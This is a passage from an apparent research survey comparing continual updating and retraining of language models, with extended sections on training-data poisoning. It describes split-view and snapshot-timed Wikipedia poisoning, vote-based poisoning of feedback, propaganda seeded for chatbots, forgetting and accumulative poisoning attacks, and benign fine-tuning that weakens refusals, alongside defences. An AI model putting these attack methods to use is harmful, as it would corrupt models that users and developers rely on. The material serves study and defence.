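But Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Tucano 2 Cool*, replaced the tokenizer when they adapted Alibaba's Qwen3 models to Portuguese, cutting the vocabulary from 151,000 tokens to 49,000. For each token that Qwen3 lacked, a program approximated it in another model as a weighted combination of shared tokens, then used the same combination to build its entry in Qwen3. The swap at first lowered the models' scores on tests of everyday language, but after further training they scored well above the original Qwen3 models.

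Better filtering of old data is a stronger reason to retrain. An update can add good text, but the poor text has already shaped the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues estimated the value of better data by training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens of their newly filtered code. The model solved 36.0% of a set of Python problems, compared with 30.5% for a model of the same size trained on the old collection.

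Better data, design and training methods can also make an old model hardly worth keeping. Corrêa and colleagues trained a new 0.6-billion-parameter Portuguese model from scratch, and it outscored their earlier 2.4-billion-parameter model, 20.6 to 17.9. Training the new model used 873 kilowatt-hours, compared with 11,749 for the old one. They changed the data, design and training method together, so the improvement can't be attributed to filtering alone.

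The surest way to remove data from a model is also to retrain it from scratch without that data. If an owner discovers private records in the training set, or a publisher withdraws permission to use its articles, further training may make the model less likely to repeat them, but it doesn't guarantee that they no longer influence the weights.

### Does an old network learn worse than a new one?

Small image networks are often less accurate when training continues from earlier weights than when it starts from scratch. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer network on half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and then on all of them. It classified 74.4% of unseen pictures correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on all the pictures from random weights. Both fitted the training pictures about equally well, so they differed in how well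 they generalized to new ones. The gap was 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, which has more kinds of object, and almost zero on an easier set of digits.

Some combinations of learning rate and batch size removed the penalty, but with those settings the old network took as long to train as a new one, and its final weights had little in common with its initial weights.

A likely cause is an imbalance in the corrections. By the second round, the network already fits the old pictures, so they produce small corrections while the new ones produce large ones. Ash and Adams reduced this imbalance by shrinking every weight and adding a little random noise before each round:

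$$\theta_t = \lambda\,\theta_{t-1} + \text{noise}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Shrinking the weights mostly preserves the network's best guess for each picture but makes it less confident, so the old pictures produce larger corrections again. This closed the gap, and the network still trained faster than one trained from scratch.

The penalty probably matters much less for language models. In the main example, the network was trained on the same pictures 350 times in each round, with no learning-rate schedule. Developers train language models on most of their text only a few times, and they normally re-warm the learning rate when they update a model. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, updated language models almost matched ones retrained from scratch.

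Dohare and colleagues studied much longer sequences, training image networks on thousands of small tasks in turn, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

Another experiment started with five kinds of object and added five more at a time, up to 100, while training continued on all the earlier ones. At first, the continually trained network did better than one retrained from scratch at each stage. It began to decline after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Resetting a tiny fraction of little-used units at every step eliminated this drop in accuracy, so fixing the problem doesn't necessarily require a new network.

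Dohare and colleagues didn't test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues later found a much milder decline in smaller language models. Their largest model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before its decline began. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, didn't fully protect these models, although a similar penalty had protected the image networks.

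Long pretraining can also make a language model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions.

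The researchers then added random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, which suggests that fine-tuning also disturbs a model more if it was pretrained for longer.

The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. If the effect depends on this ratio, it would appear in a 7-billion-parameter model at roughly 17 trillion tokens, close to what some small open models are now trained on. DeepSeek-V2, by comparison, was trained on about 34 tokens per parameter. The problem therefore probably matters more to people who adapt small open models than to the owners of the largest ones.

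Developers may also be able to avoid catastrophic overtraining without retraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which leaves the model so sensitive that small changes to its weights raise the loss sharply. Starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls may therefore help. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning of OLMo-1B reduced the damage, as did shifting gradually from pretraining to fine-tuning.

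### When domain updates disappoint

Updating a model on one language or profession can improve its style more than its knowledge. Corrêa and colleagues compared three updated Qwen3 models with a model they trained from scratch. Their easy tests cover basic language ability, and their hard tests include exam questions and reasoning. Guessing would score about zero.

| Model | Training tokens | Easy tests | Hard tests |
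|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, updated | 50 billion added | 26.4 → 39.9 | 32.4 → 30.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, updated | 100 billion added | 40.9 → 48.0 | 48.0 → 47.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, updated | 50 billion added | 52.5 → 57.4 | 63.2 → 61.0 |
| New 0.6B model | 408 billion in total | 40.3 | 1.0 |

The new model matched the smallest updated one on the easy tests but was barely better than guessing on the hard ones. Alibaba had trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, almost 90 times as many as were used for the new model. For a group of this size, training from scratch did not work as well as updating a strong existing model.

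However, all three updated models did slightly worse on the hard tests, possibly because the updates used only Portuguese text, with no replay of Qwen3's original training data.

Corrêa and colleagues also note that some earlier Portuguese projects reported large gains, while others reported small gains or declines. Training on more text didn't reliably help. Curió's developers trained one 7-billion-parameter version of their Portuguese model, which is based on Llama 2, on about 150 billion tokens and another on about 20 billion tokens of educational and scientific text. The version trained on less text scored higher on Corrêa and colleagues' tests, 45.7 to 42.8. Among Curió's models with about 1 billion parameters, the version trained on more text scored higher, 19.2 to 17.7.

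In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen assistants, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They averaged each trained model with the original assistant to preserve its ability to follow instructions, and tested 18 checkpoints along the way.

GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, soon preferred the updated models' answers. These preference scores typically reached 90% of their total gain after 1.7 billion tokens, while scores on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. With so few models, the difference in speed could be due to chance, but the judge's separate ratings showed the same pattern. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early while factual accuracy kept improving, so a briefly updated model could sound more expert before it knew much more medicine.

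On HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher after the update than before. The better of the two, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from about 0.155 to 0.18. The test used just 180 conversations, most machine-translated, and the researchers did no further instruction training after the update, so the scores may understate what a full update could achieve. Even so, they recommend adding retrieval from curated medical sources where factual precision matters most.

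### What leading laboratories don't disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers who publish their models' weights. Developers who keep their weights private generally don't say whether they made a new version by further training an old base model, how much old text they replayed or how many updates they tried and abandoned. Release dates and knowledge cutoffs don't show which method they used either.

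Corrêa and colleagues point out that few developers who release their weights also publish their training data and full methods, which outsiders would need to repeat a comparison. A developer that tries both approaches has little reason to publish the one it rejected. Nobody outside these companies can therefore say what share of leading models start from random weights, or whether the penalties measured in small networks have ever influenced that choice.

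## Why does collecting new data give attackers new openings?

Anyone who trains a model on web pages, even once, lets strangers write part of its training data. Regular updates add to that risk. The owner collects data more often, outsiders can often predict when, and people have had the least time to check the newest pages. Attackers can also study each released model before the next round. If the owner continues training from the old weights, those weights may still contain poison from earlier rounds.

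### More rounds on a known timetable

If each round of collection has a probability $p$ of letting in poison that works, and the rounds are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ rounds does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With an invented $p$ of 2%, this comes to 22% after a year of monthly updates and 90% after the 113 updates in *TiC-LM*. A filter that misses something once will probably miss it again, so real rounds aren't independent and the true figures would be lower for the same $p$. An owner who retrained from scratch every month would collect data just as often and run the same risk, so updating matters here mainly because it makes frequent releases affordable.

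Common Crawl publishes a release of roughly 2 billion pieces of content about once a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Wikipedia starts its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Of the bad edits that Wikipedia's editors eventually undo, they undo about half within five minutes and 90% within a day, according to estimates in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Most other websites have no such editors, so a false page can stay up until the next crawl and long after it.

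### Security filters had this problem first

A spam filter has to keep learning because spammers change their messages, but spammers also write much of the mail it learns from. In *Curie*, Laishram and Phoha (2016) describe the same problem in malware detectors and in systems that recognise people by traits such as their walk. A person's walk changes over time, so the system needs recent data. An attacker who slips false examples into that data can make the system accept intruders. Laishram and Phoha expect a real attacker to start by probing the finished system, which for a language model means using the public version.

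Developers can keep a classifier current in two ways. They can update it on each new example as it arrives, or they can store the examples and train a new classifier on them at intervals. Attackers can influence the data used in both methods, so training a new classifier gives no protection if some of the stored examples are poisoned.

The attacker had a much easier task in these experiments than it would have on the open web. It could add as many as one false example for every 20 real ones and was assumed to know everything about the classifier.

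### Does retraining get rid of old poison?

Later training can weaken some planted behaviour without a full retrain. A full retrain helps only if somebody has first removed the poison from the data, because otherwise the new model learns it again. DFRLab therefore oversimplifies when it calls a full retrain the only fix once harmful text has shaped a model's weights.

| Where the poison is | Updated model | Retrained model |
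|---|---|---|
| In old data, and nobody has found it | Keeps what it learned, perhaps weakened by later updates; replay can repeat the lesson | Learns it again |
| In old data that the owner has since cleaned | Keeps what it learned, perhaps weakened | Never sees it |
| In the newest data | Learns it | Learns it, with more clean text around it |
| In another developer's starting model | Inherits it | Avoids it |

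In the earlier example of five batches of 300 billion tokens, suppose an attacker gets 3 million poisoned tokens into the last batch. They make up 0.001% of an update without replay and 0.0002% of a full retraining run. But both models train on the same 3 million tokens, so if the amount of poison matters more than its share, the extra clean text in the full run offers little protection.

The case for retraining is therefore strongest when the owner has found the poison. Even then, the owner may only need to go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoned round and repeat the later updates with clean data. A firm that builds on somebody else's open model usually can't do that.

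### Pages that change after someone has checked them

Many large image-text datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. Maintainers publish the data this way partly because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users trust that each address still leads to the picture the maintainers saw.

Carlini and colleagues call an attack on this assumption split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired domain decides what its addresses return. The captions stay the same, so the attacker controls only the pictures. In 2023, someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year.

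Older lists contain more expired domains. The share of affected pictures ranged from 0.3% in a 2022 dataset to 6.5% in one from 2010. But even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures for less than $1,000.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets. They logged the requests to these domains and answered each with an error. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

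The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 pictures in the dataset, or 0.00025% of the total, and then trained a CLIP model on the result. The model put six of ten target pictures into the wrong category they had chosen. In a similar test, a safety filter that relies on CLIP flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe.

Downloading the pictures on an old list again carries the same risks as any other new round of collection. Replaying stored copies of the pictures avoids this problem.

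### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers normally train on its official snapshots. They rely on volunteers to undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if an editor undoes the change a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call a malicious edit made just before the copy frontrunning poisoning.

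An attacker can predict when a snapshot will copy an article because the snapshot program works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. The researchers could usually predict this time to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the edits that editors undo last longer than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in one snapshot. Of the 35 other languages they checked, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the highest estimate was 25%.

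These are estimates from past edit records, since the researchers changed no articles. They don't expect anyone to reach such levels in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. An attacker could more realistically target a few well-chosen articles. A dataset that includes Wikipedia more than once, as the Pile does, would also repeat the bad edit.

### What dataset maintainers have changed

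Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. COYO-700M has only a looser kind of hash, which an attacker can get around. Three large datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes.

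Rejecting every picture whose hash has changed would discard many harmless ones, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. LAION-400M's maintainers therefore made the hashes optional.

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or waiting for editors to review recent changes, but they don't report that Wikipedia has adopted either idea. Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a new page with.

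Reviewers of the paper objected that split-view poisoning works only where a standard protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked it. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none. In one dataset, the only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a reseller that was showing ads.

### Users' votes and conversations

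An attacker doesn't need a website if the model's owner trains it on users' feedback. Early experiments assumed that the attacker could write the answers as well as rate them. *PoisonBench* (2024) planted false preferences in two public feedback datasets and used a short everyday question as the trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that poisoned preferences bias the reward model, which scores answers during training, and that this in turn biases the language model. Making the model praise a chosen name was generally easier than making it criticize one.

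In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the answers, as an ordinary user can. They had a 7-billion-parameter model produce both true and false statements and recorded upvotes for the false ones. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. On questions with two options, the model chose the claim that an imaginary animal was real 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so an owner who checked only that test would probably have missed the attack.

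Honest votes did little to cancel the false ones. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary votes are about other subjects and don't counter the false claim.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. It usually went back to what it knew before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false content. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after training on 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to overwrite a fact. The effect was also much smaller with a second training method.

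Commercial services may screen votes in ways that outsiders can't see, so these results don't show how well the attack would work on ChatGPT or Claude. A fast update cycle would probably make the attack easier to refine, though. With Cursor's five-hour cycle, an attacker could see the effect of one attempt before making the next. Training on users' messages may be riskier than training on their votes, because an attacker can then write the training text directly.

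### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Some groups appear to publish material so that models will learn from it. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin material, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Investigators think the network mainly aimed to get its articles into training data rather than to reach human readers. Because of this threat, TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training text.

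Leaked files show similar plans at the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for spreading disinformation. Bloomberg journalists Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reviewed 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. The files include plans for Wikipedia-style sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence both people and chatbots. They are good evidence of intent but contain little about results.

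Pages from the Pravda network have reached Common Crawl, a major source of training data. DFRLab found 37 pages from the network's English-language site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly release, they would make up only about one page in 50,000. They could still affect what a model learns about subjects that few other sites cover.

A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because developers filter the data first. DFRLab tested this by giving the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a known article and checking whether it continued the text. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from another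 Russian propaganda site, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

Openly controlled state media probably has more influence than covert sites because there is so much of it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a large public training dataset with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with that news. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the text.

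The researchers also ran what amounts to a small continual pretraining update. They trained Llama 2 13B further on Chinese news scripted by the government, then gave it ordinary English-language post-training. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on only 6,400 of these articles answered more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese text, so a model already well trained in Chinese would probably have changed less.

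The same weakness could affect anyone who updates a model to add a language with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. This makes the training text one-sided, whether or not the governments behind it were thinking about AI.

### Did the effects come from training or live search?

A chatbot that repeats propaganda may have learned it in training or just found it on a web page. The chatbot's owner can immediately block a website from search, but can't as easily remove the site's influence from the model's weights.

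Early reports often failed to distinguish training data from live search results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) blamed training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard sentence it quoted was about the chatbots' "retrieved data". Ridl, a website about Russia, compares NewsGuard's audit with a European study that found chatbots used pro-Kremlin sites more often for questions with little coverage elsewhere. Researchers call such gaps data voids, and live search can produce this pattern even when no training data has been poisoned.

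More recent evidence also points mainly to search. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to open Russian state media and institutions. The rate didn't rise before the election, so the researchers attribute these citations to how the assistants choose sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. Because they counted citations, they couldn't detect influence from training data, which isn't cited.

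How often chatbots repeat propaganda depends heavily on the questions asked. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers, but GDI deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, found much lower rates than earlier audits, especially for general questions about Ukraine. They say those audits used too few questions. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time.

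It can be hard to tell where a chatbot's false answer came from. In March 2026, fake videos showed two rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister. Months later, for *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) asked four chatbots whether internationally known artists had criticised him. The chatbots confidently said yes in 11 of 24 answers. They could have found the story online or learned it in an update, and some may have guessed.

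Testing a model's memory without search gives clearer evidence. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. Newer models completed far more when Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the test. This is strong evidence that commercial models were trained on text from Chinese state media. It is still unclear whether they were also trained on pages from the Pravda network. DFRLab couldn't test this properly because Llama 3.1's data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its pages, and developers rarely release newer large base models.

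## Can a poisoned update make a model forget?

A poisoned update can make a model forget, at least if the model is a small image classifier whose owner keeps no old data. Researchers have cut such classifiers' accuracy on an old task by 30 to 40 points by altering the pictures for a new task. In language models, poisoned text can replace particular facts or weaken refusals, but experiments so far haven't shown an attacker wiping out a broad skill during a large update with replay.

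### Old skills that nobody tests

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights, suits model owners who can't keep old data. But without that data, they may be unable to test old skills after an update. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) exploited this in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*. Their attack adds faint noise to the pictures for a new task, so that learning it worsens the model's performance on one chosen old task but not on the others.

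The attacker trains a second network to produce the noise. The attacker simulates the update on the noisy pictures, measures the loss on the target task, and adjusts the noise to raise that loss. A penalty keeps the model's answers on the other old tasks close to what they were.

The researchers trained a classifier on five versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently, and attacked it during training on the fifth. They tested EWC and synaptic intelligence, which also protects important weights. The table gives percentage accuracy after the fifth task.

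| Method and change to the new pictures | Task 1 (target) | Tasks 2 to 4 | Task 5 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, none | 90.3 | 95.6 | 97.0 |
| EWC, random noise | 86.6 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| EWC, attack | 60.1 | 94.6 | 96.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence, none | 91.0 | 96.0 | 97.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence, random noise | 91.5 | 94.9 | 96.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence, attack | 51.9 | 94.5 | 95.9 |

An owner who checked only the new task would see accuracy drop by about one point. But the attacker had the model and the training data for every task, and altered all the new pictures. The attack was also much weaker when each task was a different pair of digits. With EWC, accuracy on the first pair fell to 43% without an attack and to 38% with one.

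An attacker who has the model may not need the old data. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed rough substitutes for the old pictures by searching for inputs that the model assigned to each old class. These worked about as well as the real pictures. On CIFAR-100 with EWC, average accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 24.7 points after the poisoned update, compared with 5.2 after a clean one.

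This attack was much easier to notice. Accuracy on the new task fell from 68% to 42%, even though this version of the attack was designed to preserve it. The noise could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, and random noise of that strength alone caused a 12.2-point loss on earlier tasks.

### Poison with correct labels

A cruder attack puts old pictures with wrong labels into the new data. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, looked for a way to do the same damage with pictures whose labels are correct. They started from the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the weights. Their method alters new pictures until

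$$\nabla L(\text{altered new pictures, correct labels}) \approx \nabla L(\text{old pictures, wrong labels})$$

Training on the altered pictures then pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabelled ones would.

Liu and Ditzler trained classifiers on five rotated versions of MNIST and poisoned 1% to 5% of the data for the last two. They also tested generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old pictures. With 5% poison, accuracy on the first task was as follows:

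| Method | Clean data | PACOL, attacker has the model | PACOL, attacker doesn't know the model | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 63.2 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 54.5 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay | 93.3 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 16.5 |

Wrong labels did far more damage, and generative replay offered little protection against them. When only 1% of the pictures were mislabelled, the accuracy of a model using generative replay fell to 50% on the first task. This is probably because the old network labels the imitations, so mistakes from one poisoned round carry over into the next.

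PACOL's correctly labelled poison was harder to filter out than mislabelled pictures. On a simple set of pictures of zeros and ones, a filter that removed the 5% of pictures furthest from their class average caught 98% of the mislabelled pictures but only 8% of PACOL's. Removing 5% at random would have caught about 5%. No filter worked well in every test, though one caught 58% of PACOL's pictures in a test with CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack also reduced accuracy less on photographs. With 3% poison, accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task fell from 78% to about 76%.

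### One poisoned task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who knows much less in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. The attacker, who might be an outside data supplier, provides the data for one task but never sees the model or any other task. The poison is ordinary image damage, such as blur.

The more effective version blurs only half the classes in the task. The network can then tell the classes apart by their blur and doesn't need to learn what the objects look like. In one experiment, a network learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes two at a time, and the attacker blurred one class in the third pair. The table shows percentage accuracy at the end of training for learning without forgetting, which trains the network to reproduce its old outputs, and for training on all the classes together.

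| Training | Earlier classes | Poisoned pair | Later classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time, clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 |
| One pair at a time, poisoned | 43.8 | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| All classes together, clean | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 |
| All classes together, poisoned | 93.8 | 46.2 | 92.7 |

The damage stayed within the poisoned pair of classes when the network trained on all the classes together. When it trained on one pair at a time, it also got worse at earlier classes and learned later ones less well.

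Testing the network on the new task might not reveal the attack. Owners usually set aside part of the new data for testing, and the attacker has blurred those pictures too, so the network's score still looks reasonable.

Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task and measuring how much each layer's activity changes after training on that task. If the change builds up faster across the layers than it did for a task known to be clean, the owner discards the update by restoring the checkpoint. The method caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half the classes, and it wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks.

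Storing old examples worked better. With 2,000 stored pictures to replay, the same attack on CIFAR-10 left accuracy on earlier and later classes almost unchanged. But the stored pictures were all clean because the experiment allowed only one poisoned task. An owner could store poison from an earlier round and replay it. The attack also needs control of nearly the whole task, as it was much weaker when the attacker blurred 80% rather than all of the pictures in the chosen classes.

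### Making a model fragile before breaking it

An owner who monitors accuracy can stop training when it starts to fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to leave the owner no time to react. Early batches leave accuracy roughly intact but make the model fragile, and one later batch then sharply reduces its accuracy. A backdoor, by contrast, takes effect after training, when a user's input contains a trigger.

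Suppose the model has weights $\theta$ and takes one training step on a batch $B$ with learning rate $\eta$. Its loss on a set of test examples $V$ becomes approximately

$$L_V(\theta) - \eta\, g_V \cdot g_B$$

Here $g_V$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the loss on the test examples and on the batch. Their product $g_V \cdot g_B$ is normally positive, because a step that helps with one set of ordinary pictures also helps with another. Suppose the loss starts at 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss falls to 0.5 if the product is 1, but rises to 2.6 if the product is −20.

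In the first stage, the attacker alters early batches to steer the model towards weights $\theta_T$ that

$$\text{minimise } g_V(\theta_T)\cdot g_B(\theta_T) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad L_V(\theta_T) \le L_V(\theta_{clean}) + \gamma$$

where $\theta_{clean}$ is the weights that clean training would have produced and $\gamma$ is the largest rise in loss that the attacker thinks will go unnoticed. In the second stage, batch $B$ arrives and one training step does the damage. This batch can be completely ordinary, though poisoning it can make the damage worse.

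The researchers tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier in two settings. In one, the attacker altered the training images. In the other, federated learning, many devices calculate corrections to the model from their own data and send them to a central server, so the attacker could alter the corrections directly.

| Attack | Accuracy before last batch | Accuracy after last batch |
|---|---|---|
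| Altered pictures, last batch only | 83.4 | 80.5 |
| Altered pictures, both stages | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Altered corrections, last batch only | 83.4 | 72.1 |
| Altered corrections, early batches only | 82.1 | 27.7 |

Owners of foundation models normally train on outsiders' data but don't accept corrections from outsiders, so the results for altered pictures are more relevant than the paper's headline result, the fall to 27.7%. In a similar test, altering only 10% of the pictures in each batch produced a final drop of about six points.

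Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) got a larger effect with altered pictures in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the first stage and to 50.4% after the last batch, though an attentive owner would have had some warning from the first drop. Their defence compares the current model's output for each new picture with an older checkpoint's output. The difference tends to be larger for poison made for the current weights, and the defence adjusts suspicious pictures before the model is trained on them.

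With this defence, the model finished at 77.3%, nine points below where it started. Limiting the size of each training step worked nearly as well, at 75.1%. An attacker who knows about the comparison can try to keep the differences small, but this also weakens the attack.

The damage needn't be permanent if the owner has saved checkpoints. But reloading one from just before the collapse may not be enough, because the model would already be fragile and the same batch could break it again.

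### How far this carries to foundation models

Abbasi and colleagues argue that foundation models are at risk because their owners keep adding new web data and must prevent forgetting. But they tested only small image classifiers, and several conditions that made these attacks work are much harder to meet with a large model.

Most of the attacks altered all or nearly all of the data for a new task, while an attacker on the open web would normally control a tiny share of an update. Model owners also filter and shuffle their data, so an outsider can't easily choose which batch comes last. Frequent updates from users' feedback, like Cursor's five-hour cycle, are closer to the conditions accumulative poisoning needs, but the attacker still doesn't have the current weights. Open models are more exposed, since anyone can study the published weights before another firm updates them.

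Owners of large models can also replay old text and test old skills, and they don't need the original training data for the tests. A few hundred labelled digits would have revealed the fall from 90% to 60% in Han and colleagues' experiment. But foundation models have far more skills than anyone can test, so damage to an obscure one could still go unnoticed.

### Tests on language models

A false statement is the closest equivalent in text to a wrong label. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 subjects, such as the fastest animal or the capital of France. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the text was false, and to over 55% when at least 90% was.

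The poison also sharply lowered scores on a common-sense test, while training on true versions lowered them only modestly. But the models trained only on statements about these subjects. A real update would contain much other text, and the researchers didn't test whether that would protect the models.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found little broad damage beyond ordinary forgetting. They trained eight models, with up to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false statements about each chosen country's capital. The models then preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. They tested one 9-billion-parameter model's general knowledge with MMLU. Its score fell by 4.4 points, only 0.3 points more than after matching training on true statements, and that difference could easily be chance.

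An owner who saw only the 4.4-point drop couldn't tell how much of it came from poison. Running a second update on trusted text for comparison would help, but it would take as much compute as the first. General tests can also miss a successful attack. In *PoisonForge* (2026), poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data for particular tasks changed 12 models' scores on three standard tests by an average of one point, and some scores rose.

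Asking a model directly about the facts isn't fully reliable either. Tian and Rizoiu also used a game in which the model answered seven yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule used the answers to choose a country's capital from eight cities. With 500 false statements per fact, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. But of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one, 26 came from those 15 cases.

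The nearest equivalent to correctly labelled poison is harmless-looking text that weakens a model's refusals. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model on just 100 such examples, selected for their unusual effect on training, can severely weaken its safety training. A filter that looks for harmful text would be unlikely to reject them. The model remained largely unsafe after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions or medical text, so an owner can't count on the next update to repair the damage.

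## How many poisoned documents plant a backdoor, and does it survive later updates?

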